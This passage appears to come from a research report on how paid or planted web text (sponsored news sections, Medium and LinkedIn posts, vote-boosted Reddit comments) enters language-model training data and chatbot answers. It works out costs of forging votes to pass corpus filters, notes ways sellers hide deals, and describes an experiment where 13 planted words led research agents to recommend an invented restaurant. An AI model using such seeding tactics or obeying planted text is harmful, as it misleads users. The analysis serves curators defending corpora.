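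Neither Ahdritz and Kleiman nor Ashkinaze and colleagues tested anything newer than GPT-5, and the latest models may do better. The tests also measured how models treat sources they look up, not sources in their training data. But Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute the weakness to training, because pretraining text comes without its source attached and a model has to learn the differences between sources mainly from superficial style. One remedy they suggest is to tell the model the source of each text during training.

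### Putting the address back

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had shown why this might help. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people whose details recurred 100 times in different wording. The rest was junk, drawn from the biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. Adding the junk cut the knowledge a model stored about the first group, measured in bits per parameter, by up to a factor of 20. When they put the same special token in front of every biography in the first group, the reduction was only a factor of two, and with 300 repetitions instead of 100 there was none.

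They compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph of Wikipedia, and conclude that a model can learn on its own which domains are worth learning from. In their data, though, a domain was worth learning from if its facts came up often, regardless of whether they were true. They also did not test a fact that appears only once under the good label, as a claim in a seller's single article would.

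Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 per cent of training, their method (MeCo) places the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model reads the name but does not have to predict it. For the last 10 per cent they leave the name out, because people will use the finished model without one. This last phase is necessary, since a model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, well below the 55.7 of an ordinary model.

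| Training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, more data | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Address first, then omitted | 160 billion | 56.7 |

The method therefore gained one point, as much as 50 per cent more data would have. The gain was uneven, with scores rising 5.2 points on one science test and falling 1.6 on a test of social reasoning, and each figure comes from a single training run. Similar gains appeared in models of up to 8 billion parameters and on three different web corpora. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a larger saving, with 60 billion tokens giving the same performance as 100 billion without the method. *Beyond URLs* (2025) gives the same figures and adds that a quality score works as well as an address if it is fine-grained enough, and that using both works no better than using either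 alone. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that such labels helped with long prompts but hurt with prompts too short to show what kind of text was coming.

Models trained this way clearly associate addresses with kinds of content. Gao and colleagues put different addresses in front of common-sense questions. The model scored 53.6 with 4chan's address, 54.7 with no address and 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. Adding a suitable address made almost no difference to the test scores of an ordinarily trained model.

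Metadata conditioning could pass a host's standing to placed text. The magnesium article would reach the model with the newspaper's domain name in front of it, just as the court reports do. If the model has learned to absorb more from documents under that name, it would also absorb more from the article, even if the article never mentions the newspaper. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and whether it occurs depends on why the method works. Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, in which case the seller benefits. Or the label may only help the model organise a huge and messy corpus, without any judgement of quality, in which case the seller may gain nothing.

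In one of their checks, they replaced every domain name with a random string, the same one for all of a site's pages, and the average stayed at 56.7. The result evidently did not depend on what the name meant elsewhere. Any standing the newspaper acquired under such a label would come from its own pages, including those in the wellness folder.

They also tried each page's full address instead of its domain name, and the average was 56.8. A label that includes the folder would at least let a model treat the newspaper's wellness pages differently from its reporting, and on this evidence it would not lower test scores.

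## Third-party pages on news sites, Medium and LinkedIn

A label that includes the folder helps only if paid text is kept in its own folder, which depends on the deal between the host and the seller. News sites sell anything from a single article to a whole section. Medium and LinkedIn let anyone with an account publish for free.

### Rented sections

Forbes Advisor is a section of the Forbes website that compares credit cards, insurance and many other products. It earns affiliate commissions, which sellers pay when a reader follows a link from the page and buys something. Readers probably assume that the business magazine's staff write it. Lofgren's *Forbes Marketplace* uses privacy policies, company registrations and a stock market filing to trace it to a separate company, also called Forbes Marketplace. Lofgren is a marketer who has made money from affiliate pages himself, and he is openly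 hostile to Forbes Advisor.

Forbes licensed its name to the company and took a stake in it, 20 per cent at first and just under 40 per cent later. By 2024 the company ran folders on the Forbes site for finance, health, home improvement and betting. Ahrefs, which sells search data, estimated that the first three drew about 27 million visits a month from search engines, nearly twice as many as NerdWallet, a personal finance specialist founded in 2009. The subjects had moved far from business, and Forbes ranked second on Google for "how to get rid of roaches".

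Forbes maintained that it controlled the company through two seats on the board. Lofgren doubts it, because the magazine's majority shareholder held one of those seats and boards rarely interfere in daily work. Magnum Opus (2022), a filing by an investment company that planned to take Forbes public, counts Marketplace as a division of Forbes and gives its results:

| Period | Marketplace revenue | Marketplace adjusted profit or loss | Share of all Forbes revenue |
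|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.3 million | –$2.1 million | 0.2% |
| 2020 | $5.7 million | –$3.0 million | 3% |
| January to September 2021 | $25.4 million | $4.7 million | 15% |

Figures for later years are guesses. Lofgren assumed that revenue had grown as fast as search visits, which gave $236 million a year. He raised his guess to between $300 million and $400 million because pages near the top of the results attract more buyers. Forbes had forecast $237 million for all its businesses in 2022, so his figure may be too high, though traffic had grown a great deal since that forecast. Google later penalised such sections. Growtika (2026), a marketing firm, estimates that Forbes Advisor had 2.3 million visits a month in February 2026, down from 23.6 million. Crawlers that collect training data can still fetch any penalised page the host leaves up.

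CNN Underscored, the broadcaster's shopping guide, combines staff work and rented space under one name. Digiday reported at the launch that CNN had considered a new brand for the guide but decided to use its own, while keeping the guide separate from the news. In 2023 CNN Underscored told readers that its team worked with editorial independence and might earn a commission on purchases. That seems to describe most of the guide, except its Money section, which covers loans and mortgages. Lofgren's *CNN and USA Today Have Fake Websites, I Believe Forbes Marketplace Runs Them* attributes that section to the company behind Forbes Advisor.

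His evidence is circumstantial, but there is a lot of it. Every staff biography he checked in the Money section had a contractor's email address. The section ran on its own copy of WordPress and had its own privacy policy in the name of Solutions Underscored LLC. That firm's registration in Georgia lists a manager with the same name as Marketplace's finance chief. The evidence is stronger for Blueprint, a similar section of USA Today, where an editor's biography linked to an email address at Marketplace's domain. The Money section drew over 600,000 search visits a month and Blueprint over 800,000.

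Lofgren does not know what CNN earned, but he describes the usual terms in *The Billion-Dollar World of Parasite SEO*, a mock guide to the business. The outside company pays for everything, and the two sides split the revenue or profit about evenly, or 60 to 40 in the host's favour if it bargains well. He heard that one major media brand received a million dollars just for signing. The outside company also promises to follow the host's editorial rules, which is little burden, in his view, because hosts soon stop checking. He gives no figures for how many do.

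Coupon directories are a simpler version, in which an outside company fills a folder with discount codes. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) names CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times among the sites that hosted one in 2024. Lists of codes make poor training text because quality classifiers favour explanatory prose, such as a friendly guide to choosing pet insurance. Product guides are therefore the part of the business most likely to end up in a model's training data, even though their publishers wrote them for search engines and may never have thought about AI.

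Disclosures about commissions probably won't make it into the training data. On CNN's Money pages, the notice sat in the navigation bar, which text extraction discards. A corpus would then include the recommendation of a lender but not the notice that lenders pay for referrals. The URL would still identify the page as part of that section, since every page in it sat under the same folder.

Sellers know this too, at least where Google is concerned. Lofgren calls a separate folder a dead giveaway, and he advises anyone who wants to hide such a deal to use the host's own folders, article feeds and similar author names. That is more work for the outside company, which loses control over page design and tracking. If curators began to downweight pages by folder, sellers would have another reason to hide deals this way.

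### Single articles

The magnesium company's purchase is smaller. Rijo cites a practitioner's 2024 estimate that one placement costs $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host site's reputation. Larger publishers sell the same kind of placement as "branded content", which Press Gazette lists as a regular part of Forbes's business.

Contributors, who write under a host's name but aren't on its staff, offer a cheaper way in if one will take money privately. Kellman (2026), in *Forbes editor out*, reports that Forbes bars both staff and contributors from accepting compensation from anyone who features in their coverage. She was writing after the New York Times reported that the magazine's top editor had lost his job after accepting $6 million from the founder of Shook Research, an outside firm that has worked with Forbes on rankings of wealth advisers since 2016. The editor called the payment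 a gift that he should have disclosed. It is unclear why the founder paid him, and Kellman mentions no effect on any ranking. Still, the episode suggests that a curator can infer little from a published code of conduct.

Labels on paid articles are unreliable even for human readers. Columbia Journalism Review showed a Forbes representative a post by a "subscriber" that was part of a "paid program" and promised details of Forbes-branded products. He conceded that it was "an example of bad labeling".

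Whether the word "sponsored" reaches a corpus depends mostly on where the host puts it. Text extraction will probably remove a banner above the headline and will certainly remove a label inside an image. It should keep an opening sentence such as "This article was paid for by a supplement company", but that sentence would hardly affect the article's quality score. A fastText classifier averages about 2,000 items for a 1,000-word article, and a single word and the two word pairs containing it make up only 3 of them. A curator who wanted to use the label would have to search for it directly, before extraction.

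Companies get press releases onto news sites by paying a distribution service. Dozens of sites then republish the text more or less automatically, often without an editor reading it. Google's policy allows wire services and syndication between news publications. For training data, the many copies matter mainly because some sites block crawlers. If thirty-nine of forty sites blocked the crawler, the text would still be collected from the last one, though with no more weight than a single copy.

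### The publishers' case

Publishers regard partner content as an ordinary way to pay for journalism. Many large publishers hope affiliate income will be their third main source of revenue, according to AdExchanger's *The Web Is Reanimating Its Affiliate Networks*. The New York Times bought the product-review site Wirecutter for $30 million and now publishes its reviews itself, and other newspapers have started their own versions.

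*Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) collects the arguments against treating such pages as spam. Richard Reeves, who heads a British association of online publishers, describes a vicious cycle in which falling revenue makes publishers cut staff and hire freelancers, and when they then look for new commercial income, Google counts the freelancers' work as third-party content. He mentions a publisher that dropped its outside coupon supplier, brought the work in-house and was penalized anyway. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, argues that hiding pages tied to commercial partnerships takes legitimate income away from newsrooms that are already short of it.

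These are reasonable objections to a search engine with Google's power, but most of them don't apply to training data. A partner page earns money when a visitor buys something. A copy in a training corpus brings the newspaper no visits or commissions, so a curator who leaves out the coupon folder costs the newsroom almost nothing. Reeves's point about freelancers still applies, because much good reporting comes from people outside the staff, and a curator who downweighted every outside author would lose much of it to exclude a few advertisers.

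### Medium and LinkedIn

The magnesium company doesn't need a deal to publish on the blogging platform Medium or the professional network LinkedIn. Its founder can open an account and publish an article about sleep under the platform's address the same afternoon. No editor reads it first, although the platform may remove it later if it breaks the rules. The article carries no "sponsored" label because nobody has paid the host. The only clue to the writer's interest may be a job title in the profile, which extraction will probably discard.

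Language models now write a good deal of the text on both platforms. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a detector and ran it on about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit (*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*). The share of Medium posts it classified as AI-generated rose from 1.8 per cent in January 2022 to 37 per cent in October 2024. ChatGPT did not exist at the start of that period, so the 1.8 per cent probably consists largely of false positives and gives a rough idea of the detector's error. On Reddit the share was only 2.5 per cent in October 2024.

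The evidence on LinkedIn is weaker. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, checked 8,795 public posts of more than 100 words from 2018 to 2024, only about a hundred a month, and judged over half of the recent ones to be machine-written. Both counts are two years old, and neither distinguishes a seeder's article from an honest one polished with a chatbot. Quality classifiers are unlikely to filter out either kind, since they tend to favour chatbot prose.

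Most of this text is hard to collect for an open corpus. Medium announced in 2023 that it would block all AI crawlers, and LinkedIn has long allowed only the crawlers on its own list. Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl included fewer than 100,000 pages from each platform. If a platform holds ten million posts (an invented figure, and probably a low one), the crawl reached at most one post in a hundred, far below the 80 per cent assumed earlier for an article on a trusted news site. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and trains its own models, does not need a crawler to read LinkedIn posts.

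### Which news sites let crawlers in

Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training bots*, reports that 79 per cent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one AI training crawler in robots.txt. The figures come from *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a survey by BuzzStream, which sells software for winning press coverage. CNN, USA Today, the BBC, the Guardian and the New York Times are among the sites that block training crawlers. Fox News, the Independent, GB News and Politico allowed every AI crawler in the survey.

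Smaller publishers are more open. Two broader surveys are useful here. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, published *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers websites of all kinds.

| Sites surveyed | Date | Refuse OpenAI's GPTBot | Refuse Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 100 leading British and American news sites (BuzzStream) | January 2026 | 62% | 75% |
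| About 500 publishers (IPTC) | November 2026 | 38% | 41% |
| News and politics sites within a general web sample (*Web Crawler Restrictions*) | 2025 | Over 14% | Not given separately |

The samples and dates differ, so the table shows only a rough pattern. It suggests that regional newspapers are more likely than national ones to allow the crawler. Regional newspapers are also the kind of host a supplement company can afford. Half of IPTC's publishers blocked no AI crawlers.

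Reputable news sites are also more likely to refuse AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60 per cent of them refused at least one, against 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. A corpus that respects robots.txt therefore loses a larger share of careful reporting than of misinformation, and a political seeder's own website can make up more of what remains with no extra effort. A seeder who wants a reputable host can check newspapers' robots.txt files, which are public, and choose a paper that admits crawlers. BuzzStream's survey, written for people who place stories in the press, advises against avoiding sites that block crawlers, partly because those sites may still appear in chatbots' live searches. But it also argues that a place in a model's own knowledge is worth more because it is harder to get and lasts longer.

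Robots.txt can also set different rules for different folders. A newspaper could close its reporting to AI crawlers and leave its partner section open, so a corpus crawled under those rules would include its advertisements but not its journalism. An advertiser who cared about training data would have good reason to ask for this, though there are no known examples.

A refusal in robots.txt is only a request, which AI companies can ignore. They can also buy pages from firms that scrape on their behalf. Anthony Katsur, who runs a technical standards body for online advertising, told publishers in January 2026 that many of their files contained typing errors or faulty settings that could make them useless. Blocking a crawler at the server is a stronger measure, but reputable sites are no stricter about this than misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that about a quarter of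 each group appeared to block ClaudeBot this way.

Blocking also came late, as the share of sites refusing GPTBot began to climb only after OpenAI announced the crawler in the summer of 2023. By the end of that year, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, 48 per cent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, and 79 per cent of those in the United States. Forbes Advisor had already been publishing since 2020, and CNN Underscored for longer.

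Common Crawl has run for 18 years and keeps its old snapshots, so a page it saved in 2021 stays available to curators even if the host blocked the crawler in 2024. Playwire's *Common Crawl Is an AI Training Pipeline* (2026) reports that the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, has demanded the removal of publishers' content from the archive. Common Crawl now publishes a list of the removal requests it has received, partly to warn people who use its data. Unless curators act on that list, a sponsored article from 2021 on a site that now blocks every crawler is more likely to end up in the next open model's training data than one the site publishes today.

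## Reddit votes as a quality signal, and the trade in fake votes

Reddit users vote each post and comment up or down, which gives curators a sign of what readers thought that a sponsored newspaper article lacks. The score, also called karma, is roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes. Curators get these human judgements on billions of texts for free, and since 2019 they have used them to choose web pages, comments and examples of good writing. A seeder who forges votes gains something different in each case.

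### How curators have used the scores

OpenAI made the use of Reddit votes as a quality signal well known with WebText, the corpus on which it trained GPT-2 in 2019. It gathered the outside pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept a page if the post containing the link had a score of at least 3. Reddit counts the author's own vote, so a new post starts at 1 and needed two more points to qualify. Users voted on the post rather than the linked page, and they upvote funny links as well as informative ones. The votes turned out to be a mediocre guide to quality. In the comparison of classifiers by Li and colleagues, the one trained only on pages linked from Reddit selected worse training text than any of the others.

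*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier corpus from the institute that later built Olmo 3. About 3 per cent of the corpus is text that Reddit's users wrote themselves, amounting to about 377 million posts and comments, or 89 billion tokens. The text dates from December 2005 to March 2023 and came through Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit. Soldaini and colleagues dropped every comment that scored below 3 or was shorter than 500 characters (roughly 85 words). They also discarded whatever authors had deleted or moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 subreddits (Reddit's individual forums) that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of adult content.

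They chose the vote rule because low-scoring comments tend to sit deep inside a conversation or to provoke angry exchanges. Neither reason concerns whether a comment is true. When they read a sample, posts looked better to them than comments. They describe no vote rule for posts, and they set the minimum length at only 400 characters. If the magnesium company had started its own thread in 2022 instead of replying to someone else's, it would have needed no votes.

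Soldaini and colleagues also tested three ways of turning a thread into training text: treating every post and comment as a separate document, joining the comments into a dialogue, or putting the whole thread into one document. Small models trained on separate documents did best, so they used that format. A planted comment is therefore separated from the replies beneath it. If a pharmacist answered "there's no good evidence for this", the correction became another document and entered the corpus only if it was long enough and had enough votes of its own.

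Li and colleagues used votes to choose examples for their quality classifier. They paired questions on r/ExplainLikeImFive with their highest-scoring answers, keeping only pairs in which the question scored at least 0, the answer scored at least 5, and the thread had at least three comments. They broke ties by choosing the longer answer. About 100,000 of the classifier's 200,000 positive examples came from these threads.

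An answer chosen this way is used only to train the classifier and does not enter the corpus by that route. If the magnesium company's answers had been chosen from a hundred of those threads, they would have made up one in 2,000 of the positive examples. The classifier might then have given the word "magnesium" slightly more weight, but each word counts for so little in the score of a long article that the company would hardly have noticed.

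Ettinger and colleagues used multiple-choice questions based on Reddit in Olmo 3's midtraining. They describe selecting subreddits by subject, but they don't describe selecting comments by score. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 370 million questions in seven formats, and the researchers used 101 million of them, averaging 58 tokens each.

In a trial on 10 billion tokens, Ettinger and colleagues replaced half of the ordinary web text with these questions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose from 55.6 to 58.8, but its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 22.4 to 21.2. Curators keep using Reddit despite the spam because of gains like the one on MMLU. However, rewriting posts as questions could remove a poster's doubt, turning "it worked for me, no idea why" into an answer option marked as correct.

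| Corpus | Text that needs the score | Rule | What the text gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (2019) | Post containing a link | Score of at least 3 | The linked page enters the corpus |
| Dolma (2024) | Comment | Score of at least 3, and 500 characters | The comment enters the corpus |
| Dolma (2024) | Post | No vote rule described, 400 characters | The post enters the corpus |
| DCLM classifier (2024) | Answer on r/ExplainLikeImFive | Highest score in its thread, at least 5 | It becomes an example of good writing |
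| Olmo 3 midtraining (2025) | Post and comment together | Choice by subreddit | It becomes a multiple-choice question |

### A low threshold and a "top answer" rule

Forged votes work differently against a fixed threshold such as Dolma's and against a rule that takes only the best answer in a thread. Suppose a planted answer has an honest score of $s$ and the best rival answer in its thread has a score of $M$. The number of forged votes it needs is

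$$n_{\text{threshold}}=\max(0,\;3-s)$$

$$n_{\text{top}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\max(5,M)-s\bigr)$$

where the second formula assumes that the planted answer is longer than its rival and so wins a tie. An answer with only its author's vote has $s=1$ and always needs two more to pass Dolma's threshold. To become the top answer it needs 1,999 votes in a thread where the best rival has 2,000, but only five where the best rival has 6.

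The "top answer" rule therefore protects threads that many people have read, but does little for those with few readers. It also limits each thread to one answer, whereas ten planted comments in the same thread could all pass Dolma's threshold.

Because the score is upvotes minus downvotes, forged votes can also keep text out of a corpus. If a careful comment saying that trials of magnesium for insomnia have been disappointing has a score of 4, two forged downvotes take it to 2, and a curator with Dolma's rule drops it. Under the "top answer" rule, downvotes on the leading answer help the one in second place. There are no known cases of anyone doing this to influence a corpus, but it would cost no more than forging upvotes.

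A corpus keeps the score that a text had when someone copied it, so the copy does not change if Reddit later cancels the forged votes.

### One early vote

Honest users who see an early upvote might add some of the votes a seeder needs. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of a first vote in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using an unnamed news discussion site. Over five months they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a single upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than if it had received no vote, and the upvoted comments finished with scores about 25 per cent higher on average. Downvotes had no lasting effect because other users offset them.

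*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2017) repeated the experiment on Reddit. One random upvote raised the final scores of posts by about 11 per cent on average but did not raise those of comments. A random downvote lowered the final scores of comments by more than a third. Dolma's vote rule applies to comments, so on this evidence seeders would have to supply the upvotes themselves, but if they downvoted someone else's comment, other users' votes might lower its score further.

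Even where the effect exists, it matters less for a low threshold than the percentages suggest. A rise of 11 or 25 per cent adds 110 or 250 points to a post with 1,000 points, but half a point or less to a post with two.

### What fake votes cost and how many last

A NATO-accredited research centre for strategic communications in Riga buys fake engagement every year to see what happens to it. Its latest test leaves out Reddit but is still the best available guide to how such a market works. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) put up 126 non-political posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025, using 28 accounts they had created. They then paid ten providers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers.

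They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 fake accounts. The reported cost was €252, about a quarter of a cent per item. The report also gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, so one of the two figures may be a mistake, though the price was very low either way.

They checked the engagement again after four weeks and the accounts after five:

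| Platform | Bought engagement still there | Fake accounts removed | Price of a fake account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 82% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 56% | 55% | 6.7 |
| TikTok | 68% (83% in the report's text) | 4% | 7.2 |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% | 71.5 |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% | 0.8 |
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% | 11.6 |

Closing a fake account doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky removed over half the accounts but none of the engagement. A curator therefore can't assume from a platform's count of closed accounts that its scores are free of fake engagement.

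Platforms are getting better at stopping fake engagement. They removed half of the fake accounts on average, up from 13 per cent in 2024, and providers delivered only 76.5 per cent of orders within three days, down from 96 per cent. Complaints helped less, and when Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the remaining accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, an academic price index, tracks the price of the text-message checks needed to open fake accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used it for six platforms, none of them Reddit. The cheapest checks cost a few cents. The index doesn't cover the price of votes.

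The only figure for the cost of fake Reddit votes is weak. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives a price of $0.02 per upvote, so the 20 votes it says would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote cost about 40 cents. The price comes from a seller's page, and nobody seems to have tested whether the votes arrive or how long they last.

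With that price the two rules can be compared in money. If each vote costs $p$ and a share $r$ of the bought votes survives until someone copies the data, then $n$ effective votes cost

$$C=\frac{p\,n}{r}$$

There is no measured value of $r$ for Reddit. Borrowing the lowest figure in the table, 43 per cent for X, gives the following rough costs:

| Target | Effective votes needed | Cost (illustrative) |
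|---|---|---|
| One comment over Dolma's threshold | 2 | $0.09 |
| Top answer in a quiet thread (best rival at 6) | 5 | $0.23 |
| Top answer in a busy thread (best rival at 2,000) | 1,999 | $93 |

A seeder could lift a thousand comments over Dolma's vote threshold for what it costs to push one comment to the top of a busy thread. At the minimum length, those comments would total about 125,000 tokens, or one in every 24 million of Dolma's three trillion tokens. The cheapest newspaper placement in the estimate that Rijo cites costs $600.

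These sums leave out most of the expense, which is writing a thousand comments that don't look like advertising and posting them from accounts that Reddit does not close. Raising the threshold from 3 to 20 would do little to deter vote buying, since the cost of votes would rise from 9 cents to only about 88 cents a comment. It would also remove many good answers in small subreddits where nothing gets 20 votes.

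### What Reddit catches

Reddit described its defences in an update of 6 July 2026. Its systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). TNW's *Reddit fights AI marketing 'slop' with its own AI* dates that figure to the first quarter of the year and adds that users saw 20 per cent less spam than a year earlier. Reddit now uses large language models to look for coordinated behaviour that older tools missed, and it screens new accounts before they can post. Volunteer moderators made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025.

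Global Dating Insights reported that Reddit had also removed nearly 2 million fake votes on posts each day over the previous three months, and MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) repeats the number. At two cents each, these votes would have cost about $40,000 a day, but many probably came from operators who run their own bots and pay nobody. Nobody has reported a figure for comments, although both Dolma and the DCLM classifier rely on comment scores.

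These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how much spam Reddit missed. On its first-quarter earnings call, Reddit (2026) counted more than 25 billion posts and comments over two decades, an average of a little over 3 million a day. The 25,000 that Reddit catches would be under 1 per cent of that, and the current daily volume is probably higher than the average. Removals can also rise because the filters improved or because there was more spam to find. The 20 per cent fall in the spam users see is better evidence, though Reddit can only measure exposure to spam it has recognised.

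In late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began an experiment in which they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it (Chen 2026, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*). They did not tell the subreddit's users or moderators until afterwards, and there was an outcry when they did. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts early on, hiding those accounts' comments from everyone else without telling the account holders.

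So Reddit caught 62 per cent of the accounts, better than the average in the Riga test, but the remaining 13 were enough for the researchers to continue. Over about four months the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", which users of the subreddit award to comments that changed their mind. A seeder who can write such persuasive comments may not need fake votes.

Reddit has since tightened its checks and now makes accounts that look automated prove that a human runs them. Novaknown objects that Reddit asks for this proof only from accounts it already suspects, so a convincing account never faces the check.

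### Marketing aimed at live answers

Most people who plant text on Reddit today are trying to influence chatbots that look things up, not models in training. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports, based on company executives and outside studies, that Reddit is one of the sources chatbots cite most often. Marketers call planting text for chatbots to find answer-engine optimisation (AEO) or generative engine optimisation (GEO).

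The subreddit r/biohackers covers supplements and experimental drugs, which is close to the magnesium company's line of business. Its moderators announced that they would ban new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, short chains of amino acids that companies often sell on a grey market as health products. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes their explanation that "companies are using us for AEO". The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, a machine-written entry in the organisation's log of AI incidents, classes the case as an incident because the spam had already harmed the community.

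The moderators had a choice much like the curator's, and they gave up honest discussion of peptides, one of the subreddit's most popular subjects, along with the advertising. They read the threads every day and could see who was posting, but they still concluded that they could not tell honest posts from advertisements.

One of the moderators later sent an example to 404 Media, which describes it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. An apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and attached screenshots from an app. The moderator attributes some of the comments that followed to bots. The user then edited the post to add a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderators deleted the thread because they believed the app's makers had written it. Such edits are a problem for curators because a post keeps its score when its author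 changes the text, so readers may have voted for something quite different from the archived version.

The same article reports an experiment by Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University on "deep research" agents, programs that search the web and write an answer with citations. These agents cited user-written sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia in about half of all queries. The researchers copied real comments, added promotional text, and fed the altered copies to the agents as if the agents had just found them, without posting anything on Reddit. In one test, they took a comment from a subreddit about food in Austin and added a sentence recommending an invented Mexican restaurant. The agent recommended the restaurant and linked to the thread.

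As few as 13 words were enough, especially if they closely matched the wording of the user's question. Zhang's explanation is that the agents treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost alike, which fits the weak ability to judge sources that Ashkinaze and colleagues measured. The test did not involve votes, because the researchers gave the text directly to the agents. On Reddit itself, votes might help a thread appear in search results.

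A campaign designed to influence live chatbot answers is poorly suited to training data. Thirteen words on their own would fall far short of Dolma's 500-character minimum, although they would pass at the end of a longer comment. TNW quotes the head of a marketing agency who has got clients' posts into ChatGPT's answers within a day. Reddit later removed some of them, so she keeps posting new material. That works for a chatbot that searches the web every time, but Dolma's curators discarded posts that moderators had removed, so a planted post had to stay up until someone copied it.

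Some of these posts will reach training data anyway. Reddit told investors on the same earnings call that AI models rely on its conversations to "train and power their products", so a post written for this week's search results can also end up in a later model's training data. The original Dolma can't contain any of these posts because its Reddit text stops in March 2023. Common Crawl collects few Reddit pages, so the developers most exposed to this year's fake votes are probably those that license Reddit's text.

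### Posts written for AI systems

A few people write on Reddit for AI systems to read, and they have nothing to sell. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes users who had become deeply attached to a persona their chatbot had adopted and posted on its behalf. Some of the posts were prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others were written so that future models would learn from them.

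Her account collects examples that one person found by reading, so it can't show how common such posts are, and it doesn't show that any model has picked up a persona from them. But it does reveal a gap in the vote rules that exists even when every vote is real. These users gather in small subreddits where like-minded people sincerely upvote one another, so a comment needs only two friendly readers to reach a threshold of 3. Reddit has no reason to cancel those votes, and a curator who sees only the score can't distinguish them from the votes of two chemists in a chemistry subreddit.

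## How much placed text survives filtering, and what it does to a model

The earlier estimate of how often a model sees a placed article relied on a guess about the chance that the text passes a curator's filters. Graf and colleagues measured that chance for one kind of placed text, comments that readers leave under someone else's page. Many sites publish comments without a contract, a fee or an editor. The filters keep or drop a comment together with the page above it.

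The researchers worked on saved pages from a December 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced the existing comments on those pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the altered copies through the tools released with Olmo 3. As a check, they left comments on a private copy of the blogging software WordPress and found the text both in the page's code and in the extractor's output.

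Their inclusion probability is a product of three terms, each conditional on the one before:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page takes comments})\times P(\text{comment extracted})\times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

The last term combines three filters, which the table lists separately.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
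|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment area | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the blocklist and other crude rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality threshold for its topic | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The crude rules and the language filter together let through 11.6 per cent of the pages. When Ettinger and colleagues built the real corpus, 15.4 per cent of documents passed the equivalent steps, so the simulation looks realistic up to that point.

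### What the 0.13 per cent measures

Graf and colleagues compare their result with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3. Their 0.13 per cent is a share of pages as the crawler saved them, whereas Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent is a share of the documents left after filtering and deduplication. Wikipedia's share rises to about 0.11 per cent in the final training mix.

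A fairer comparison assumes that pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages. If a seeder commented on every page in the archive that takes comments, 2.4 per cent of the surviving documents would then carry a planted comment, more than twenty times Wikipedia's share. A seeder who reached a hundredth of those pages would affect 0.024 per cent of documents, less than a quarter of Wikipedia's share, and each comment would be about a tenth as long as an average Wikipedia entry.

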